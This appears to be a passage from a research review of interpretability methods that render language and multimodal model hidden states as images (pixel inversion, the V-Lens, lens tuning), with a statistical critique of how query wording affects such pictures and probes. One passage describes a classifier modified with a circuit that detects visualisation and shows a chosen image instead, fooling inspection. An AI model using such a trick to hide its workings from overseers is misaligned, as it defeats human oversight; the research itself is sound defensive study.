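The judge's question also affects the result. The same picture can count as "winter" under one question and as nothing in particular under another, even though Gemma has not changed. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that many of the images GPT-5 recognised would have puzzled a person. That is acceptable for showing that words and images correspond, but less so for seeing what the model associates with a word.

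With these qualifications, the animal results are good evidence that the correspondence exists at layer 1. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that the alignment between vision models and language models peaks in the middle to late layers. The two findings are compatible, since a correspondence can be present at layer 1 and still be strongest in later layers.

### Pictures of words

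Many of the images contain the concept's name, or other words about it, in visible lettering instead of depicting the concept. This happens from layer 1 onwards, which suggests that Gemma connects written words in a picture with the same words in its text input very early. Wybitul and colleagues did not count these images, but they noticed that many of the objects and cities GPT-5 recognised without a hint had images of this kind.

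Fort and Whitaker had met the same problem with CLIP. They added the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" as a second target with a negative weight, so that the search moved away from images full of text.

Lettering would complicate any comparison of queries. If three wordings all contained "dock" and all produced an image with "DOCK" written across it, the images would agree perfectly, but we would learn nothing about piers or water from that agreement. The two recipes might also produce different amounts of lettering. Near the start of the model, the hidden state at a word's own position probably still carries a lot of information about which word it is, and an image of the written word may match that state easily. Using the last position of "Tell me about dock" instead might produce fewer letters and more water, though nobody seems to have tried it.

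### When the search finds nothing

At layers 15 and 20, recognition fell to nearly zero for almost every category. If pictures were the only evidence, Gemma would seem to represent the concept of a frog at layer 10, lose it by layer 15 and partly recover it by layer 25.

Wybitul and colleagues computed directions for "apple" and "orange" and compared them with 100 photographs of apples, 100 of oranges and 100 images of white noise. In the early and late layers, each direction was closer to photographs of its own fruit than to photographs of the other. Between about layers 15 and 22, both directions were closer to white noise than to any of the photographs. A search that maximises similarity at those layers will therefore move towards noise, however well the model represents fruit.

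When Wybitul and colleagues used the single best-matching patch in each photograph instead of an average over all patches, the right fruit still scored higher at every layer. The trouble therefore seems to lie in how the patches are combined. The collapse remained when they replaced their weighting with a plain average for the animals. But at layers 15 and 20 they had used the even setting of τ, which is already close to a plain average apart from the preference for the centre, so a more selective weighting at those layers might still recover the animals. The collapse may also be specific to Gemma, since InternVL 3 8B, a second vision-language model, showed no such drop when they repeated the experiment on animals.

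A recognisable image of a frog shows that the direction contained information about frogs, because the frog could hardly have come from anywhere else. An unrecognisable image has many possible causes. The search may have stalled, the preference for broad shapes may have excluded the right picture, or the judge may have needed a hint. Wybitul and colleagues therefore treat their recognition rates as a lower bound. For example, famous people scored near zero at every layer, but this could be either because Gemma does not connect their names with their faces or because the judge declines to name people from their faces.

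Experience with CLIP supports this caution. Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models were very poor at producing images, for no obvious reason. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* reports that searches produced more realistic pictures when they matched the vector of another image than when they matched the vector of a text. It suggests this is because CLIP keeps image and text vectors in somewhat separate regions, so a text may be a difficult target even when the model has learned exactly what the text describes.

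The same problem would affect a comparison of the two recipes. If the bare word gave a frog and "Tell me about frog" gave static, the second direction might still contain everything the first does, in a form this search cannot turn into a picture. Two clear pictures of different frogs would be better evidence that the wording had changed the direction.

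## Drawing a hidden state with the model's own image generator

A search over pixels can produce static even when its target contains the right information. With a unified model, a researcher can avoid this problem by passing a hidden state to the model's own image generator and looking at the result.

*Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025), a survey, sorts these models by how they produce images. Some use diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it step by step. Others are autoregressive and write an image one token at a time, like text, and a third group mixes the two. Braun and colleagues built their method, the V-Lens, for six open models. Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0 process text and images in one shared stack of layers. BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 draw with a second set of weights, which reads the text representations at every layer. Liquid and Janus-Pro are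 purely autoregressive. (*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) uses the name V-Lens for an unrelated tool that measures how states in an image encoder affect a model's final state.)

### Two forerunners

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to describe its own hidden states. They ran the model on one prompt, copied the hidden state of a word, and substituted it for the hidden state of a placeholder in another prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X". The model then continued the second prompt. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", states from the first two layers of one model produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom, and the state from layer 6 produced one of Diana.

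In an ordinary text-to-image system, a text encoder processes the prompt and a separate diffusion model generates an image from the encoder's last layer. *Diffusion Lens*, by Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), instead feeds the diffusion model the states from an earlier layer, after applying the encoder's final normalisation. Common animals such as the kangaroo appeared in early layers, but the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly appeared only in late layers. Among simple prompts about coloured objects or spatial relations, about 80 percent of those that failed at the last layer had produced a correct image at an earlier one.

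Both methods share a weakness with the V-Lens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the insertion point can add information that the copied state did not contain. These layers can also override information that it did contain. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the state of "broccoli" from a sentence about purple broccoli and asked the model whether the thing was green or purple, and the model answered green. They report that readings were 18.84 percent less faithful on average for nouns with a strong usual association.

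### Moving the state into a drawing request

The V-Lens inserts the state at "thing" in "a photo of a thing", or at the bare word "thing" for SenseNova-U1, whose system prompt already asks for an image. Hidden states at different layers have different averages and scales, so Braun and colleagues adjust the state before they insert it. Let h be the hidden state at layer ℓ, and let R be the layer at which it enters the drawing request. Then

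x = h − μ_ℓ

v = μ_R + s_R · Dx / ‖Dx‖, with D = diag(σ_R / σ_ℓ)

Here μ_ℓ is the average hidden state at layer ℓ, so x is the difference between this state and the average. The matrix D rescales each coordinate separately. If a coordinate typically varies by 1 at layer ℓ and by 4 at layer R, a deviation of 3 becomes 12. Dividing by ‖Dx‖ keeps only the direction, and s_R then sets the length to the usual distance from the average at layer R. Braun and colleagues estimated all these values from ordinary text passages, so they did not fit the lens to any pictures.

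The adjustment matters a lot. In BAGEL, the full method produced the object for 10 of 35 questions that describe an object without naming it, and for none when either average was left out. Across three models, the V-Lens succeeded on an average of 33 percent of such questions, compared with 25 percent for an unadjusted copy of the state and 11 percent for the final normalisation that Diffusion Lens uses. Writing the word itself into the request, without its hidden state, succeeded on 3 percent, so the generator's usual picture of an "animal" can't explain most of the successes.

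To choose R, Braun and colleagues put twelve concrete nouns, including "spider" and "piano", one at a time into the sentence "Yesterday I saw a … on my way home". They copied each noun's state into the drawing request at the same layer, and CLIP ranked 100 concept names by how well they matched the resulting picture. R is the tested layer at which the correct noun ranked first most often, or the latest such layer if several tied. BAGEL got all twelve nouns right at layer 8, eight of them at layer 12 and none from layer 16 onwards, so its R is layer 8 of 28. R is layer 24 of 42 for SenseNova-U1 and layer 9 of 32 for HunyuanImage-3.0. For Show-o2 it is layer 27, the last of 28 when counting from zero.

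The difference in R affects how far one can trust a picture. Suppose the state of "animal" in a question about the biggest land animal produces a picture of an elephant. The state may contain the concept of an elephant, or it may contain only "very large" and "lives on land", from which the remaining layers compute "elephant". BAGEL has 20 layers left to do this and Show-o2 has one, though Show-o2's image generator might still fill in some of the detail.

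### When the picture ought to change

Braun and colleagues tested the lens by keeping a word fixed and changing its context. One test used 20 words with two meanings. A sentence might mention a furry bat asleep in an attic and then a wooden bat among baseball equipment, and the lens had to produce an image of the animal from the first "bat" and of the sports gear from the second. Another version of each sentence reversed the order of the two meanings, and each word's score was the average across both versions.

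The other test used 30 pairs of questions, each describing an object without naming it. For example, one question described a huge land animal with a trunk and tusks, and its partner described a whiskered Arctic animal with flippers and tusks. The lens read the hidden state of "tusks" in both questions and had to produce an elephant for the first and a walrus for the second.

They drew each state three times from different random starts. Three vision-language models judged whether each picture showed the intended object, the alternative, both or neither. A state succeeded if at least two judges accepted at least two of its three pictures, and a pair succeeded only if both of its states did. Human raters agreed with the judges on at least 88 percent of a sample of pictures.

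| Model | Two meanings, of 20 words | Same test, labels swapped | Unnamed objects, of 30 pairs | Same test, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 12.5 | 6.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Show-o2 | 15 | 7.5 | 8 | 4 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 15 | 7.5 | 4 | 2 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 15 | 7.5 | 6 | 3 |

The swapped columns are Braun and colleagues' estimates of chance. They randomly decided whether to swap the labels in each pair, so the elephant question might be labelled as requiring a walrus, and then rescored the whole test. They repeated both steps 10,000 times and averaged the results. The p-value is the share of these relabellings that scored at least as high as the true labels.

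The average is narrower than their description of it as an estimate of what pictures that ignore context would score. If "tusks" always produced an elephant, no pair could succeed under either labelling, and the score and the estimate would both be zero. The test measures whether two different pictures go with the right texts. A pair that succeeds under the true labels still succeeds only when the random choice leaves its labels alone, which happens half the time, so each estimate is half the real score.

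The exact halves also imply that no pair was reversed, with a walrus for the elephant question and an elephant for the walrus question. A reversed pair would succeed after a swap and raise the estimate. With no reversals, the p-value for n successful pairs is about (½)ⁿ, which fits the reported 0.25 for BAGEL's two pairs and 0.004 for Show-o2's eight. BAGEL's result is not statistically significant because two successes could never give a p-value much below 0.25. For words with two meanings, the evidence is strong in all four models, with p-values of 0.0001. Liquid and Janus-Pro also did well on this test, with 12 and 11.5 words.

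The two pictures of "bat" should differ because the word's meaning changed, and a lens that drew the same bat twice would have missed that. Pictures of "dock" after "harbour" and after "laptop" should differ for the same reason. But the three dock questions all asked about the same kind of dock, so a change of meaning would not explain differences between their pictures. Whether a change of picture counts against a model depends on whether the wordings were supposed to mean the same thing, and no measure of image similarity can determine that.

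The unnamed objects further complicate the comparison. When the hidden state of "trunk" produces a picture of an elephant, the picture shows something the sentence added to that state, which may not be what the word itself stands for.

### Layers and positions

Braun and colleagues also used 16 other questions that describe an object without naming it. For example, answering "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" requires identifying a spider before giving the answer "eight". For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly without naming the object, then generated images from hidden states at many layers and positions. At layer R, the state at the last word of the description ("webs") produced an image of the object for at least two thirds of the questions in all four diffusion-based models and in Liquid.

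In Show-o2, the state at the last position before the answer behaved quite differently:

| Show-o2 layer | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of the description, of 15 questions | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Last position before the answer, of 15 questions | 0 | 0 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Object named in a plain sentence, of 15 objects | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A researcher who checked that position only at layer 22 or layer 27 would conclude that the model did not represent the spider there. The lens worked at both layers, where it drew all 15 objects from their names in plain sentences. Telling the model the object's name before the question did not change the pattern. At layer 24, 11 of 14 drawings were correct, and at layer 27 again none were.

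The last layers probably drop the spider partly because they have to produce the word "eight". That can't be the whole reason, because in the plain sentence the state of "spider" also has to help predict the next word by layer 27, and the spider is still visible.

The most informative tokens were often ones with little content. In Show-o2 and SenseNova-U1, the object often appeared in images drawn from tokens that only mark the structure of a chat, such as the marker that opens the reply. Braun and colleagues also asked Show-o2 to copy an unrelated sentence while thinking about an object. When the object was a bicycle, the layer 25 hidden state at the word "the" in the copy produced an image of a bicycle from all three random starts, and from none without the instruction. In a wider search of this kind, 97 of the 105 successful readings were at "the".

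### What text readouts found in the same states

A text readout converts a hidden state into a ranking of words. The best-known version, the logit lens, applies the model's final prediction step to a state from an earlier layer. Braun and colleagues tried this and two more elaborate readouts on the states they had drawn, and counted a success when the start of the object's name was among the ten most likely tokens. At layer R, readouts from the last word of the description succeeded on at most 4 questions in each of the four diffusion-based models, while the pictures showed the object for 8 to 10. On the tests of context, the readouts succeeded on none of the unnamed objects and at most 2 of the 20 words with two meanings.

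The test was easier for the pictures, because the judges chose from four options, while a word was ranked against the whole vocabulary. The word readouts also pick out what the model is likely to write, which after "webs" is "have", not "spider".

At later positions, the logit lens sometimes did better than the V-Lens. In HunyuanImage-3.0, the logit lens found the object at some later position for 8 of 12 questions, while the V-Lens found it for only 1. Those states evidently contained some information about the object, but the image generator did not draw it.

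### Correct answers with wrong pictures

The clearest failures involved pronouns. Braun and colleagues wrote pairs of texts such as "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it." and the same text ending in "He lit it." They drew the hidden state of "it" in each text. Show-o2 produced both objects correctly for 16 of 20 pairs, SenseNova-U1 for 4, and BAGEL and HunyuanImage-3.0 for none.

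These models could still usually work out what "it" referred to. On a larger set of test texts, BAGEL named the right object 78 percent of the time and SenseNova-U1 83 percent. A model that reads from left to right doesn't have to resolve the reference at "it", because when a question about the object comes later, the model can attend directly to the candle, the sandwich and the verb. The state at "it" may therefore never represent the sandwich, even in a model that reliably gives the right answer.

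The image generator can also introduce errors. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave unified models questions that they could answer in words or with a picture, such as "Who is he?" and "Generate an image of him" (*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*). On questions of world knowledge, BAGEL was right 88 percent of the time in words and 59 percent in pictures, and Show-o2 was right 86 and 56 percent of the time. These were ordinary drawing requests, with no transplanted states.

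In *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked for pictures that required some reasoning, such as a picture of 3 − 2 erasers. BAGEL scored 0.03 out of 1 when it drew immediately and 0.51 when it first reasoned in words. Its poor drawings are therefore weak evidence that it can't do the subtraction. Braun and colleagues themselves state that a missing picture does not show that a hidden state lacks the concept.

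### Teaching a state to produce the right picture

They then trained the hidden states to produce correct pictures, a method they call lens tuning. They froze the image generator and added small trainable adapters to the layers before R. The adapters were active only while the model read the source text. They used the model's own pictures of the correct object as targets.

Training works by adding noise to a target picture. If z is the picture in the generator's internal form, ε is random noise and t is the noise level, the generator receives

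z_t = (1 − t)z + tε

and has to predict ε − z, the difference between the noise and the picture. It also receives the drawing request with the pronoun's hidden state in it. The loss is the squared error of the prediction:

L = E ‖ f(z_t, t, c(h)) − (ε − z) ‖²

where f is the frozen generator and c(h) the request containing the state h. The only way to reduce this loss is to change h so that it helps the generator to recover the right object.

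On new texts, the share of pairs with both pictures correct rose from 2 to 86 percent in BAGEL, from 11 to 94 percent in SenseNova-U1 and from 6 to 86 percent in HunyuanImage-3.0. Both pictures were correct for 92 to 99 percent of pairs with unfamiliar objects or sentence forms, and for 70 to 84 percent of pairs with unfamiliar verbs.

The comparison with other kinds of training is particularly useful. These are the results for BAGEL:

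| Training | V-Lens pictures correct (pairs) | Pictures for "A photo of it." correct (pairs) | Object named correctly (texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 0.8% | 77.9% |
| Naming the object in words | 2.2% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Lens tuning | 86.1% | 9.4% | 73.5% |
| Drawing from the full text | 6.4% | 85.4% | 78.2% |
| Matching the state of "it" to the object's name | 67.8% | 6.4% | 53.7% |

Training BAGEL to name the object made it almost perfect at that task but left the V-Lens pictures as bad as before. Lens tuning repaired the pictures without making the model better at naming. The pictures and the answers seem to depend on largely separate things, at least for pronouns, so a correct picture does not guarantee that the model will use the concept correctly. SenseNova-U1 is a more extreme case. After training that matched the state of "it" to the state of the object's name, its pictures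 were right for 85 percent of pairs, but it named the right object for only 5 percent of texts. It still answered 96 percent of general questions correctly.

Lens tuning probably creates a representation of the sandwich at this position from knowledge held elsewhere, rather than revealing one that was already in the state. The adapters change the layers that produce the state, and they may have learned to bring the object to a position where the original model never put it. The success with unfamiliar objects gives some support to the view that the sandwich was already there, since the adapters can't simply have memorised which noun goes with which picture. The model's answers also show that it already had most of the knowledge needed to choose between candle and sandwich. A useful control would be to tune a model that can't resolve the pronouns at all. If its pictures improved as much, the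 adapters would be supplying the knowledge as well.

Tuning can create a false picture, so a picture from a tuned model is evidence about that model, not necessarily about the original. In another experiment, Braun and colleagues used stories in which an object changed or stayed the same, such as white bread that went into a toaster or stayed in its bag. When they trained Show-o2 on pictures of the wrong outcome, it drew that outcome for 49 to 56 of 80 stories, up from 33.

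The new states do have some effect on what the model writes. Training on the right outcomes raised Show-o2's correct answers on these stories from 36.3 to 49.6 percent, while training on the wrong ones left them at 34.6 percent. Braun and colleagues then used a second set of 56 stories and copied the tuned states of the story's subject into the untuned model. Its correct answers rose from 41 to between 47 and 49. They did not compare these states with states from a model tuned on other pictures, so the gain may not come from what the pictures showed. In HunyuanImage-3.0, correct answers rose from 40.0 percent to 50.8 after training on the right outcomes and to 47.5 after training on the wrong ones, which suggests that most of the benefit there had little to do with the pictures' content.

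### Changing the drawing request

In all their tests of context, Braun and colleagues varied the source text and kept the drawing request the same. They reworded the request in only one experiment, in which they inserted unadjusted copies of two states at once, one for a colour or pattern and one for an object. The usual request was "a photo of a plain thing", with the states in place of "plain" and "thing", and the alternative was "a photo of a thing that is plain".

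When the states came from an explicit phrase such as "red car", the success rates were identical under both wordings in all four models. When they came from a short story in which "it" stood for the car, Show-o2 succeeded on 5 of 8 new pairs with the usual wording and 4 of 8 with the other, and HunyuanImage-3.0 succeeded on 3 of 7 with each. BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 almost always failed with either wording. The wording seems to matter little here, but the numbers are very small, and equal success rates do not mean that the pictures were alike.

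A larger change in the request had a much larger effect. The correct object is the same whether BAGEL is prompted through the V-Lens or with "A photo of it." written after the full text. After lens tuning, BAGEL got 86 percent of pairs right through the lens and 9 percent right with the written request. After training on the written request, it got 6 percent right through the lens and 85 percent right with the written request. A pair counted as right if the written request succeeded from both of two random starts, or the lens from two of three, but this difference in scoring is far too small to explain the gap. BAGEL can learn to draw the right object in response to one request and still fail on most pairs with the other.

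Nobody appears to have measured how much rewording "a photo of a thing" in several ways changes the pictures of a single hidden state, compared with changing the random start.

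## Telling the effect of the query from other causes of change

Before attributing a change in the picture to the wording, a researcher needs to know how much the picture changes when the wording stays the same. It can change a lot, because inversion rarely has a single solution. CLIP compresses an image's 150,528 numbers into 512, so to a first approximation there are at least 150,016 independent ways to adjust any image's pixels slightly without changing CLIP's output. A vast number of images match "a photo of a dock" about equally well, and the caption doesn't determine which one a search finds.

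### One target, many images

Researchers who visualised image classifiers had already found that pictures of one concept can differ without any change in wording. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), by the three researchers who made the fooling images, shows eight types of picture that all activate one classifier's "grocery store" output.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues looked for such variety on purpose by optimising several images together, with a diversity term that rewarded differences in texture. For one neuron, the ordinary search had produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur texture. Because the term rewards differences, it can also bring in unrelated details.

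Goh later built faceted visualisation on this method, and *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) applied it to CLIP. With it, a researcher can search separately for different kinds of image that activate one neuron, such as faces and lettering. OpenAI, in its summary, describes many of the neurons as extreme examples of neurons that respond to several distinct cases.

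A query could have a similar effect. The dock question with the word "scene" might favour a wide view and the multiple-choice question a close-up, even if the model would classify either picture as a dock under either question. The pictures would then differ even though the model's concept of a dock had not changed. Scoring each finished picture under the other question takes little compute and helps to check for this. If the probability of "dock" stays high both ways, the two searches have probably found different members of one set. A low score is harder to interpret, because images that a search has fitted to one prompt tend to be fragile.

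The search settings also affect which solution the search finds. Some methods rescale the gradient so that broad patterns grow faster than fine ones. *Feature Visualization* explains that this doesn't change the best solutions, but it does change which of them the search is likely to reach. Two researchers could use the same model, query and starting noise and still get different docks if only one of them blurred the gradient.

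The less the target specifies, the more the search or generator has to fill in. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) trained a diffusion model to turn a classifier's features back into images, always with the same text prompt, "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image". When the generator received separate features for each region of the original photograph, the classifier, ConvNeXt, gave the new image the same top label as the original 76 percent of the time. A second version received only the average over all regions, and the figure fell to 18 percent. This version also relied much more on the text prompt to produce natural-looking images. A caption or a concept direction is a single vector with no layout, so pictures made from text are probably closer to the second case.

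### One image, many functions

Conversely, two queries can produce identical pictures when the model is computing different things. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated an extreme case by adding a small circuit to a classifier. The circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or an image being generated for a visualisation. The altered units respond to photographs as before, but during a visualisation they respond to whatever the researchers have chosen, such as the Mona Lisa. Altering all the final-layer visualisations reduced accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

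A model is unlikely to acquire such a circuit by accident, but Geirhos and colleagues also proved that for any neural network there is another in which the same two images give a unit the same highest and lowest values, while the unit responds very differently to other images. Without further assumptions, no method that predicts the unit's response to new images from those two images and their values can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing halfway between the values. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore ideas and not to confirm them.

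They also tested an unmodified classifier by measuring whether its synthetic image of, say, a cat activated the same units as photographs of cats. They scaled the results so that 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

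The same kind of scale would help with queries. A cosine of 0.8 between two docks from different queries is hard to interpret without the values for two docks from the same query and for a dock and an obelisk.

### A toy model of two queries

A small calculation shows why raw similarity is a poor guide. It uses the three parts from the discussion of CLIP's templates: v for the concept, t for the query and i for their interaction. Let an image be a vector x of length one, with the score

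a(x) = x · (v + t + i)

The score is highest when x points in the same direction as the sum in brackets, so the best image is that sum divided by its length. Each case below has two queries about the same concept, with query parts (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

| Concept part | Interactions | Cosine between the best images | Cosine after subtracting the query parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | none | 0.9 | 1 |
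| (1, 0, 0) | none | 0.5 | 1 |
| (3, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) | 0.5 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the two sums are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Their dot product is 9 and each has a squared length of 10, so their cosine is 0.9. In the second row, the concept part is weaker, so the wording makes up more of each image and the cosine drops to 0.5. But the concept part is the same for both queries, and subtracting the query parts raises the cosine to 1.

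The third row has the same raw cosine as the second for a different reason. The concept is strong, but each query changes it differently. Subtracting the query parts leaves (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2), with a cosine of 9/13, or about 0.69. Correcting for the template alone cannot remove that difference.

In practice, the query part has to be estimated by averaging over many concepts in the same template, much like the average that Wybitul and colleagues subtracted from their directions. Pictures of docks alone would not show which of a template's effects apply to every concept and which are specific to docks.

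The model can also include a fixed image prior, represented by a fourth coordinate that the regulariser always pushes to 3. For the weak concept, the sums become (1, 1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 1, 3), and the cosine rises from 0.5 to 10/11, or 0.91. This high cosine does not by itself show strong agreement between the queries, because different concepts can produce the same value. If a boat has a concept part of the same size in a fifth coordinate, a dock and a boat from the same query also have a cosine of 0.91.

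The toy model leaves out the random start because a score of this form has only one best image. Real searches have many, so an experiment also has to measure how much the result varies with the start.

### Splitting the variation

The design that separates these causes crosses concepts with queries and repeats every combination with several random seeds. Twenty concepts, three queries and four seeds would make 240 images. At MIMIC's 15 minutes per image, that is 60 hours on one graphics processor. A separate image model, which had no part in producing the pictures, then turns each one into a vector y:

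y = overall mean + concept + query + interaction + seed

The variance of y splits into the same four parts. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the concept accounts for 50 percent of it, the query for 10, the interaction for 15 and the seed for 25. The average squared distance between two images is then twice the sum of the parts in which they differ:

| Pair of images | Parts that differ | Average squared distance |
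|---|---|---|
| Same concept and query, new seed | seed | 50 |
| Same concept, different queries | query, interaction, seed | 100 |
| Different concepts, same query | concept, interaction, seed | 180 |
| Different concepts and queries | all four | 200 |

A researcher would calculate the shares from the distances. The seed share is 25, half of the first distance. The concept share is 50, half of the gap between 200 and 100, and the query share is 10, half of the gap between 200 and 180. The total is 100, half of 200, which leaves 15 for the interaction. Someone who made only one picture for each wording of each concept would measure the distance of 100 but would not know that new seeds alone produce a distance of 50.

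A large query share means that a template adds much the same content to every picture, such as sky and water. A large interaction share means that the wording affects different concepts differently, as we would expect if the representation changed. It could also come from the search, if some combinations of template and concept are harder to turn into a picture. For words with two meanings, a large interaction share may be the correct result.

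The same numbers give the reliability of a picture, meaning the correlation to expect between the concepts' positions under one query and their positions under another. For one image per concept it is

50 / (50 + 15 + 25) = 50/90 = 0.56

The reliability calculation omits the query share because the query moves all the concepts' pictures by the same amount. Averaging over several images reduces the interaction and seed shares. With three queries and four seeds per query, they fall to 15/3 and 25/12, so reliability rises to 50/57.1, or about 0.88.

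Adding queries raises reliability more than adding seeds. Twelve images from a single query would have a reliability of 0.75, and more seeds could not raise it above 50/65, or 0.77. Twelve queries with one seed each would reach 0.94. But with only one seed per combination, the researcher could no longer separate the effect of the interaction from that of the seed.

Using matched seeds makes a small effect easier to see. Neukirch and colleagues reduced one concept in a classifier's features to a quarter of its strength, then generated images from the original and altered features with the same seed. They repeated this for five seeds and took the median difference at each pixel. One could compare two queries this way by starting both searches from the same noise. Runs with different seeds would still be needed to show how much the images ordinarily vary.

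### Controls for what the split can't show

The calculation would attribute to the concept anything that varies by concept but not by query. In MIMIC, that includes the prior built from statistics of photographs of the target. A prior shared by all concepts becomes part of the overall mean, but one specific to the target would raise the concept share even if the language model contributed nothing. The remedy is to remove the fixed prior or mismatch it, for example by using the statistics of obelisks in a search for docks.

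Experiments on an image classifier suggest how much such a test could matter. *VITAL* (2025) generates images by matching their features to those of 50 real photographs of the target class. CLIP correctly identified 66.6 percent of these images, but only 47.3 percent when the reference photographs were corrupted at the heaviest of three levels. The classifier under study still recognised 99.9 percent at that level. With random photographs from outside the class, the images became incoherent. A good deal of what made the images recognisable therefore came from the photographs, and this could not be detected from the classifier's own score.

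For the same reason, the recogniser should be independent of the model under study. *VITAL* tested an older method, DeepInversion, and found that the classifier assigned all of its images to the right class. CLIP ranked the right class in its top five for at most 55 percent of those images, compared with 92 percent of real photographs. Neukirch and colleagues found better agreement when they passed images made from one classifier's features to two others. The label matched 60 and 65 percent of the time, close to the original classifier's 63 percent. This is encouraging, but all three classifiers were trained on ImageNet and may make the same mistakes.

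A recogniser must also be given a query. The CLIP evaluation for *VITAL* averaged the usual 80 templates for each class name. GPT-5's verdicts on the Gemma pictures depended heavily on the question it was asked, so the recogniser's query should stay fixed while the query to the model being studied varies.

Running the query without the concept shows what the template contributes. The researcher could replace "dock" with a neutral word such as "object" or "scene" and leave the rest unchanged. If the picture for "scene" already shows sky and water, those features shouldn't count as associations with docks. No word is entirely neutral, so it makes sense to try several and compare their results with the average over many real concepts.

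Shuffling the concept labels shows how much agreement would arise if the concepts did not correspond. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes a careful version of this test for sets of vectors for six emotions, each set obtained from a different source of stimuli. The researchers fitted a transformation that aligned five emotions in one set with the same five in another, then checked whether it also aligned the sixth. They repeated this with shuffled labels and reported how far the result with the correct labels exceeded the shuffled results. Holding out one emotion matters because a transformation fitted to all six pairs may align them well even when the labels are wrong, especially if the emotions in each set are about equally far apart.

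Label swaps need enough concepts. With only dock, compass and obelisk under two templates, the labels can be matched in just six ways, so perfect agreement would occur by chance one time in six. Braun and colleagues faced a similar limit when BAGEL succeeded on only two pairs.

### Same concept, different templates

One comparison of this kind exists for concept directions, though not for pictures. In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. They wanted to detect dangerous concepts, such as gasoline near a stove, in the models' hidden states and weaken them before the robot acted. They derived each concept's direction from many sentences about it, so they checked whether the style of those sentences affected the result.

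For "knife", the templates included instructions to move a knife, to pick one up and to interact with one in some way. For each family of templates, Wen and colleagues generated new sentences, recorded the hidden states in the last layer, and took their first principal component, along which they vary most, as the concept's direction. Directions for the same concept under different templates had a substantially higher cosine similarity than directions for different concepts under the same template.

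They compared the second and third rows of the table of distances. The result implies that the concept matters more than the template. The comparison would be more informative if it included the first row, the similarity between directions from two fresh batches of sentences in one template. Without that, we can't tell how much of the remaining difference comes from the template and how much from the particular sentences.

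Two probe directions for the same concept can also be more similar to each other than to those for other concepts and still differ greatly. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) compared probe directions from two datasets for each visual concept. For orientation, the two directions had a cosine of at most 0.20, which in most cases was still higher than the similarity to other concepts. A cosine of 0.20 is well above chance, since two random directions in 2,000 dimensions, for example, typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, but it still means the directions are nearly perpendicular. The two datasets covered different tasks, so the low value may reflect the data rather than an unstable concept.

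The knife templates were much more alike. All of them were instructions for handling an object, and Wen and colleagues required the concept's name in every sentence, with no synonyms. The directions may therefore agree partly because the hidden states carry information about the word "knife". A comparison with sentences that used "the blade" or "the thing for slicing bread" would be a stronger test.

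Other evidence suggests that the directions track something about the objects. For seven concepts, Wen and colleagues retrieved the ten new examples in which each direction was most active. On average, 88 percent matched the concept, compared with 31 percent when they shuffled the labels and 26 percent for random directions. Two of the researchers judged the matches from both the images and the task descriptions. Since a description would often name the object, this test can't rule out the word as the cause either.

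They also rebuilt the whole safety system with each of two template families. Attacks succeeded 8.1 percent of the time with one family and 8.7 percent with the other, a smaller difference than the spread between runs in their main experiments. The robot completed 75.6 and 74.9 percent of its ordinary tasks, respectively, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the 59.2 percent they report elsewhere for the same model and benchmark. Even if both comparisons hold, similar success rates would show only that either set of directions was good enough for the safety system, which acts on up to eight concepts at once and could tolerate some error in each.

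## Probes whose readings depend on the prompt

Researchers have compared prompt wordings far more often with probes than with pictures. Probing can mean giving a model a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checking whether it supplies "Florence". It can also mean training a small classifier on hidden states, for instance to separate true statements from false ones. A classifier can detect information that the model never outputs, but its results can still depend on wording because every hidden state comes from some prompt.

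### Filling in a fact

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, a test that turns facts into fill-in sentences and scores a model on how highly it ranks the right word. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang and colleagues pointed out that a model might fail on "Obama is a ___ by profession" and succeed on "Obama worked as a ___". They raised accuracy from 31.1 to 39.6 percent by searching for better prompts. They argued that the score from any one prompt is a lower bound on the knowledge a model contains.

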